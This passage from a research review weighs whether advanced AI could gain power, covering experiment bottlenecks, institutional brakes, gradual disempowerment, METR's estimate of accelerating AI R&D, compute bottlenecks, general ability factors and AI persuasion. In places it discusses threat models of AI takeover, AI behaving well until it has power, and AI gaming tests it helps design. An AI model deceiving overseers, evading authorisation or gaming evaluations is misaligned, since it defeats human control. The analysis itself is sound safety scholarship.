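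That ceiling follows from how the model defines intelligence. In the model, the weaker agent picks the best hypothesis at least one time in ten, whether the pool contains twenty hypotheses or a trillion, so it never needs more than ten tries on average. In reality, someone who chooses fairly well on easy problems may have almost no chance of spotting the right idea on a very hard one. If the weaker agent's β fell to 0.001, the ceiling would be 1,000 times. The model also gives both agents the same hypotheses, so it leaves out the advantage of thinking of something that wasn't on anyone's list, which is a large part of what people mean by scientific genius.

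Luuk also ran simulations in which some discoveries make others possible. In the four settings below, agents began with a tenth of the useful knowledge, and nine out of ten hypotheses were certain to be useless. Each test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In two of the settings, agents also had to wait for authorisation at ten points. The table gives the average time an agent took to make every gain available to it.

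| Setting | Perfect chooser (β = 1.0) | Poor chooser (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9.4 | 90.3 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 50.3 | 146 |
| Physical | 902 | 8,753 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 1,732 | 10,093 |

The perfect chooser took 9.4 units of time in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. Even the poor chooser in the digital setting finished in about a tenth of the time the perfect chooser took in the physical one. These figures illustrate Kelly's point well but aren't independent evidence for it, because the perfect chooser needed about nine tests in either setting and Luuk had made each physical test take a hundred times as long. The hypotheses also interacted more in the physical setting, but that seems to have made little difference to the perfect chooser's time.

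The assumption that a test takes a fixed amount of time is questionable, because a more intelligent researcher might design one experiment that settles many questions, or build an instrument that makes later experiments faster. Luuk replies that researchers must also spend time testing new methods, but accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the simulation leaves this out. An agent with many laboratories could also run tests side by side. Luuk answers that this doesn't make any single test shorter, and that some experiments can't start until others have finished.

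Luuk also concludes that the authorisation delays reduce the advantage of intelligence. In the digital setting, they make the perfect chooser more than five times slower and the poor chooser only 1.6 times slower. However, the perfect chooser still finishes almost three times sooner than the poor one. Agents in the model also cannot hack or talk their way past an authorisation. Luuk argues separately that persuading one operator achieves little if a critical action needs approval from several people, or a physical key.

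Luuk accepts that the need for experiments offers little protection where tests are fast and nobody has to approve anything, as with some software vulnerabilities and automatic transfers of money. It offers none if existing knowledge is enough to cause a catastrophe. The model therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an AI needing new physical technology to become dangerous must wait for the necessary experiments, however well it chooses them. In other cases, safety depends on limiting what the AI can do, and Luuk notes that companies have commercial reasons to loosen those limits.

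### Institutions as a brake

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". People today have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people working unaided. Society also limits what AI can do, often for reasons other than preventing an AI takeover.

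Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine's play. In particular, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. One test of AI persuasion asked people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

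Narayanan and Kapoor think people could lose control of AI only if growing capability first gave AI systems a great deal of power. Those who fear superintelligence often expect this to happen, so they concentrate on giving the systems the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from getting that power. They expect organisations to give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable with less important ones. For example, if someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

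Developing a new technology and putting it to use takes time. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around it. The program AlphaZero learned games in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades. A mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand their tests only gradually.

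These examples are good evidence that useful technology spreads slowly through organisations that must choose to adopt it. They are less relevant to an AI that breaks into computers, because its victims don't have to adopt anything. A record of good behaviour also doesn't prove much if a system behaves well only until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and argue that AI can help people detect it. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about power.

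Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position with more emphasis on rapid progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. But they still think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of social change more than AI's capabilities will.

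Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, while clinical trials still take years. They think most people stop the analysis there. They want to know whether computer simulations or different regulation could speed up testing so that patients benefit sooner.

Their example also shows why slow institutions may not reliably delay dangerous uses of AI. Rules that delay dangerous uses often delay good ones too, so people have strong reasons to change those rules. Kapoor and colleagues want reform themselves, and would rely less on delay and more on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harmful uses and unexpected events. Resilience could protect people even after AI has become widespread, but someone has to build it before they need it.

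### When people hand power over

Patel's conclusion is less reassuring than his opening argument. He thinks intelligence matters much more for whole societies than for individuals, partly because intelligent people cooperate more and help one another succeed. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, not that one AI will outthink everyone.

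A commenter under the essay replies that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and transfer its memories. If so, the distinction between individuals and societies gives little reassurance about AI, since a company made up of a million AI copies would be more like the society of Trevithick's Britain than like Trevithick alone.

Such a company wouldn't have to seize anything, because customers would buy its better products and investors would fund it for its profits. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if AI improved only gradually and no AI systems conspired to take power.

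They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If it lived on taxes from AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to care what its citizens want. People also earn most of the money they spend by working, and their spending influences what companies produce. If AI does their jobs, they will lose much of that influence unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale.

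Competition makes it hard to avoid handing decisions to AI. As in Branwen's argument about tools and agents, a company that checks every decision its AI makes may lose business to one that lets its AI decide alone, even if nobody at either company thinks machines should be in charge.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to spread from one part of society to another. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to correct what the market is doing. For a time people might be richer than ever, living on investments or government payments, while losing influence. In the worst case, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

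This is a strong answer to Patel's point about authority, since an AI doesn't have to win authority that people keep giving it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if a person must approve every decision an AI makes, the person usually ends up as a rubber stamp, or the company loses to a less safe competitor. But they expect other controls to survive, such as audits and automatic shut-offs, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They note that among four developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than its more aggressive rivals.

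People can easily trace a car crash to the company that made the car, which gives the company a reason to prevent crashes. A slow loss of human influence would be more like the harms people attribute to social media, whose causes are hard to prove. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that neither market forces nor regulators have dealt well with social media.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out people's ability to fight back. Jedlička argues that feedback in their account only makes the problem worse, whereas real societies also produce feedback that slows or reverses a trend. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also react to what they expect. Customers who wrongly believe a bank is about to fail can make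 it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social upheaval before the AI arrives.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, and the gradual scenario is less likely to unfold smoothly than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. They consider resistance but doubt that it would succeed against pressure from so many directions. Whether it succeeds depends largely on when it comes. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers, so it loses most of its force once AI can do their jobs.

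## Is AI speeding up its own development?

How much time people have to resist depends partly on how fast AI improves, and therefore on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, doing roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, the use of AI, and the performance of released and unreleased models.

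### What METR found at Anthropic

METR set out its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which came out on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The table gives the main figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

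| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate 1.9 times the earlier one means that the past year brought roughly as much improvement as two years used to. METR considers the 1.9 figure very uncertain and would not be surprised if the true one were closer to 1.3 or 3.

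METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest a steady pace with a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared. That explanation no longer works once the unreleased models are added. The recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

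METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the 80% is right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, rather than about 1.9 times. The 80% is a judgement, because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without AI.

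Outsiders can't check much of that judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not have settled the question.

Some readers also doubt METR's independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the report "commissioned by Anthropic" and notes that the company was about to go public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models for the work.

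Anthropic's public estimate of the speed-up was more modest than METR's, even though a company that is selling shares has an obvious reason to seem close to a breakthrough. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public statement in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The result also surprised people with no obvious interest in exaggerating it. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

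In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the work AI does

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their research they hand over to AI. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both claims appear in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others. The 10% of OpenAI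 researchers who used AI most heavily went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

The 26% can't by itself explain a doubling of speed. Suppose those tasks used to take 26% of the staff's time and now take none. The remaining work takes 74% as long as the whole did, so the staff can do about 1.35 times as much. Any larger gain has to come from elsewhere, such as AI that helps people with the other 74%, or does more or better work than they would have done.

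The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the jump from 1% to 26% provides little evidence about an intelligence explosion. People can delegate a task without automating the whole process, and a company can automate a process without making faster progress. Narayanan compares AI research with software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code. They release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the companies still need engineers. He expects AI to take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, leaving people to do the essential but hard-to-describe work between tasks. Anthropic's chart also has a higher level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, and AI does none of the company's research at that level.

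This comparison suggests that a company's progress is unlikely to leap as soon as AI does most of its tasks. It is weaker evidence about what happens when AI can also decide what to do next, because AI would then take over much of the work between tasks. Narayanan himself treats a closed loop with no people in it as a different and more dangerous case, and thinks it would be a good target for regulation.

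Measures of individual productivity vary widely. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), of METR, put the eightfold figure into several standard economic models and found that, if each line of code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

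Staff surveys give lower estimates. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had affected their work, the median answers were that they worked three times as fast and that their work was 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027. Speed rises more than value partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

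Surveys of this kind are unreliable. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic had also reported that AI made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for every member of its technical staff being able to do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post says that trade being an even one is very unlikely.

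Model progress is a better measure than any of these because it reflects only work that improved the models. METR's much smaller figure of 1.9 therefore matters more than the eightfold increase in code.

### Why the acceleration might not continue

If AI made research twice as fast and the effect then stopped growing, developers would get ten years of progress in five, but this would not be an intelligence explosion. For an explosion, the resulting AI systems must speed up research again, by enough to overcome whatever makes further progress harder.

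The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such growth is unlikely to last. An intelligence explosion would require intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence. One reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, for example in chess programs and weather forecasts.

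Even in the chip example, the returns to research were high. The research workforce grew 18-fold, a little more than four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times over roughly the same period. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought nearly five doublings of density. Software may be very different, but the example shows that ideas can become much harder to find while the returns to research effort stay well above 1, the level at which progress in software would sustain itself.

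Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. If each doubling of software efficiency makes the software only slightly more capable, the feedback may produce only what Ord describes as an explosion in labour, with a vast workforce of good researchers but no superintelligence.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but calculates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to become self-sustaining. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and warns that he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

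*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's argument that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Naam also argued that each increase in capability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that keeping up the pace will take exponentially more compute and money. Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

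Naam wrote that in September, and METR's report six weeks later is fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic had accelerated. The report doesn't refute his estimate of the loop's strength, because a weak loop can produce a one-off speed-up. How reassuring his estimate is depends on why the loop is weak. If it is weak mainly because people still do most of the research, it will strengthen as AI takes over more of that work. More automation will help far less if the main reason is that each improvement makes the next much harder to find.

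The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose November 2026 essay Smith also summarises, accept that AI progress has accelerated. But they find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and they infer from their economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Companies have also been spending far more, which is a good reason not to credit AI with all the recent progress. METR's finding on compute answers only part of this objection, because it rules out faster growth in training compute but not, for example, more spending on experiments.

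However, the growth equation implies that the cost per unit rises whether or not there is an explosion. Garicano and Imas's result makes an explosion less likely, but how much less depends on how large that rise is compared with the number of AI researchers that better software makes available.

That comparison is what Eth and Davidson mean by the returns to research effort. In a follow-up paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The range covers completely different futures. If compute is fixed, AI does all the research and no work is duplicated, each doubling of software efficiency takes:

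- nearly three times as long as the one before if the returns are 0.4,
- 11% less time if they are 1.2,
- 39% less time if they are 3.6.

Even the bottom of this range is above Naam's implied 0.1 to 0.2, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI does all the research, whereas Naam starts from data on the loop as it works today. No fully automated company exists, so neither has data on one.

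### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Even returns above 1 might not be enough if research needs computing power as well as ideas. GovAI notes that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. If the supply of chips stayed the same, the new researchers would have to share it for their experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. They used a standard equation for how two inputs combine:

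Y = [a · K^ρ + (1 − a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Y is research output, K is compute for research, L is research labour, and the parameter a sets the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, compute limits output however many researchers there are.

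Suppose, for illustration, that compute and labour have equal weight, and that AI multiplies the labour by 1,000 while the chips stay the same.

| Elasticity σ | Research output multiplies by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 |

If σ is 0.5, even a million times as much labour would not quite double output. An AI company in that position would get a modest boost from automation and then have to wait for more chips.

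Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative prices changed. If a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper, it can presumably replace one with the other.

Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In the simpler version, they counted all the compute available for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per researcher. That suggests compute and researchers are good substitutes, with σ at about 2.6.

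In the other version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments the compute allowed at the scale of the leading models. These models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. The companies did not respond by replacing large experiments with more researchers, so Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at about zero. By this estimate, researchers can make almost no progress without experiments on large models.

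The two versions disagree because they make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If a trick that works in a small model usually works in a large one, AI researchers can run millions of small tests on existing chips, and the simpler version is closer to the truth. If many improvements show up or fail only at full scale, the number of large experiments limits how fast research can go. The data can't show which assumption is right, because they cover only four companies, and predicting the effect of a thousand times more labour means extrapolating far beyond anything those companies have tried.

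More recent evidence slightly favours the optimists about self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this conclusion is among the hardest for outsiders to check. A year is also too short for a chip shortage to matter much if companies are still buying more chips.

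### Is AI research as easy to check as mathematics?

Patel, who argued in May that power doesn't come from intelligence, would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind in the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He thinks they will then match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

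Patel changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel thinks progress was so fast because a computer can check whether an answer is right, so an AI system can practise thousands of times and learn from the results. He argues that the same is true of AI research.

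His argument has three parts:

1. AI companies mainly care whether a method makes training cheaper or models more capable, and they can find out by trying it.
2. Many advances in AI come from persistence and from combining existing ideas, which AI systems already do extremely well in mathematics.
3. A better learning method usually helps with many kinds of task, so a system that is good only at AI research can produce successors that are good at much else.

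Patel illustrates the claim about combining ideas with the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. Many researchers had already seen that its central mechanism, attention, could help models handle longer texts and train in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that had read everything and tried every promising combination might have found it sooner.

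Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He also thinks the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a long list of solved puzzles may not help them much, but an AI company would be very happy with many small tricks that made training cheaper.

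This reply seems right about improvements to existing methods. It is less convincing if today's methods have a limit that only a new kind of idea can overcome. Narayanan reports that in his team's tests, AI agents doing open-ended research were weak in creativity and judgement, though he accepts that developers might fix these weaknesses soon.

Cindy Wu argued on X that most of the work in AI is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can improve without cheating. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good scores already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. A change that raises many different scores is unlikely to be a trick specific to one of them.

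That answers the objection for some abilities but not all. A model can become better at predicting text without becoming better at planning a research project, which nobody can measure as well. Epoch AI found that even the best models fell short of its standard for employees, which suggests that the scores leave out something important. Using many scores also makes it harder to cheat, but a system that helps to design the tests may find ways to do well on all of them.

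Wu also complained that Patel assumed AI would automate the production of training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested where progress in the first stage of training had come from by comparing data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in fields such as law or medicine. This is evidence against the idea that AI researchers will get stuck without outside experts. But the test covered only the first stage of training. Later stages teach models to do specific kinds of work, where expert knowledge may matter more.

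Another reader, who uses AI every day at work, told Patel that nothing like this was happening there. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but he thinks it doesn't need to be good at ordinary jobs. He argues that a system that excelled only at AI research could compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and that its successors would be good at ordinary jobs too.

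A computer can usually check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power, but the only sure way to check a new training method is to train a model with it. That may take minutes for a small model, but for a leading one it takes months and a large share of a company's chips. AI research is therefore about as easy to check as mathematics only to the extent that small experiments predict large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree on whether they do.

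### What experts expect

In interviews that Severin Field and colleagues published in March 2026, 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They largely agreed that AI would go from assisting developers to doing the development itself, but disagreed about what would happen next. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. People inside the companies see more of the evidence, but they may also be more inclined to believe their work is important. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, before nearly all the measurements described here.

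Forecasts have since moved earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down considerably. Its forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so these forecasts and METR's report are not independent reasons to expect an intelligence explosion.

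In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether software could improve enormously with a fixed supply of chips and little new data from the real world. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does all the research, progress will probably accelerate a lot, and that present weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn something, will disappear fairly quickly. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for such a long run of improvements. Neither considers the difference between 20% and 50% huge, and both think society needs a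 plan in either case.

Whether an intelligence explosion is coming affects how much warning people would get. If Erdil's median forecast is right, governments have more than a decade to prepare for full automation, while under Kokotajlo's forecast they may have about a year. Smith, who calls himself agnostic about the explosion, doubts that the question matters much in practice, because AI is improving so quickly without one.

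### A test that could separate the two sides

Another year of rapid progress would not settle the question, because companies will keep adding chips and both sides expect AI to help with research. The most informative test would measure how long each successive doubling of software efficiency takes when AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, with each improved system doing the next round.

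The results would soon look very different depending on the returns to research effort. If no work was duplicated, the fifth doubling would take about 63% as long as the first with returns of 1.2, and twice as long with returns of 0.8. A company could begin with small models, on which AI can already do much of the work, and then check whether the same improvements help large ones. If the doublings got faster but the improvements failed at full scale, the believers would be right that AI can speed up the search for ideas, but the sceptics would be right that compute limits progress.

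Nobody outside the AI companies could run this test on the leading models, but the companies' own records could provide part of the answer. GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside AI companies and require the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. The companies would also need to report how much compute they used to find each improvement, so that the effect of better AI can be separated from the effect of more chips.

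## Do other abilities come with general intelligence?

Even if AI speeds up its own development, the resulting systems could be very good at research and programming but poor at persuasion, strategy or judgement. How likely that is depends on whether abilities tend to occur together, as they partly do in people.

### The general factor in people

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 0 if two scores are unrelated and 1 if they rise exactly in step. Correlations between mental tests are almost always positive, so a single score, called the general factor, or g, can summarise much of the difference between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that g typically accounts for 40%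 to 60% of the variation in test results.

That share depends mostly on the average correlation. If there are n tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the largest factor's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.4, the largest factor accounts for 46% of the variance in scores, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated.

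Separately designed sets of tests produce general factors that correlate above 0.95, so the general factor, or g, depends little on which tests are used. It also predicts how people do at school and at work. Psychologists still disagree about what causes it. Some think it reflects a single underlying capacity, such as the brain's speed or efficiency. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which it shares with other tests, or that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more of everything else. If either of the last two explanations is right, developers can't build one general capacity into a machine and expect the other abilities to follow.

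Creativity and emotional intelligence are only loosely related to general intelligence. The psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies of nearly 46,000 people in a 2005 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and creativity test scores. In 2021, Anne Gerwig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, such as uses for a brick. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman's 2010 meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.25 for emotional intelligence when people had to solve problems about emotions, but close to zero when they rated their own emotional skills.

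These relationships are weak. With a correlation of 0.25, people in about the 98th percentile for intelligence would on average be in only the 69th for creativity, and with 0.17, they would be in the 63rd. The true relationships may be somewhat stronger, because creativity and emotional skill are hard to measure. But someone chosen for brilliant reasoning could easily be ordinary in both, as the missing-qualities objection implies.

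However, these studies compare people with one another, and almost everyone in them can hold a conversation, tell when a friend is upset and think of a few uses for a brick. General intelligence might be essential for reaching that level even if it explains little of why some people exceed it. The correlations also can't show what a machine could learn if its developers trained it for a particular skill.

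### The general factor in AI

AI systems' scores on different benchmarks rise together even more closely than people's test scores do. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the scores of 96 configurations of AI models on 12 benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard from July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how much effort it puts into an answer. Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents and following instructions. The other four imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps.

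Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the largest factor accounted for 79% of the variation. The four work benchmarks did not form a separate group, so a model that was good at hard science questions was usually good at those tasks too. Similarly, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70%.

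But scores can rise together even if no ability helps another. Children's shoe sizes rise with their reading scores because both increase with age. Newer AI models likewise have more computing power, better data and more training in nearly everything. Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the general factor. After Zhu adjusted for date, the factor accounted for about 60% of the variation the benchmarks share, down from 74.5%.

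A strong general factor remains after this adjustment. The adjustment could be too harsh, since later models may have improved partly through real gains in general ability. It could also be too lenient, because a rich company can improve many abilities separately and release a model that is better at everything than a poorer company's model from the same month. Krakauer adds that AI companies work to raise their models' scores on known benchmarks, whereas nobody designs people to do well on mental tests.

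The factor may also become weaker as developers specialise. Krakauer tracked four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. The later group had four models, so this is weak evidence. Zhu's larger and more recent sample shows no comparable drop, although it uses different benchmarks.

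The leading models do differ in their strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. On the equivalent index for software engineering, it scored 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. These gaps are small, and both systems are extremely good at mathematics and programming.

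The larger problem is that benchmarks cover few of the disputed qualities. A strong general factor across science questions and office tasks doesn't show whether the same models can win an argument, run a business or recognise a promising idea, so researchers have to test those abilities directly.

### Persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, which are the largest tests of persuasion. Almost 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them of a position the researchers had chosen. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

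Conversations with the most persuasive model in the third experiment, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points on average. In the first experiment, conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained a month later.

The experiments compared several ways to make a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in percentage points |
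|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

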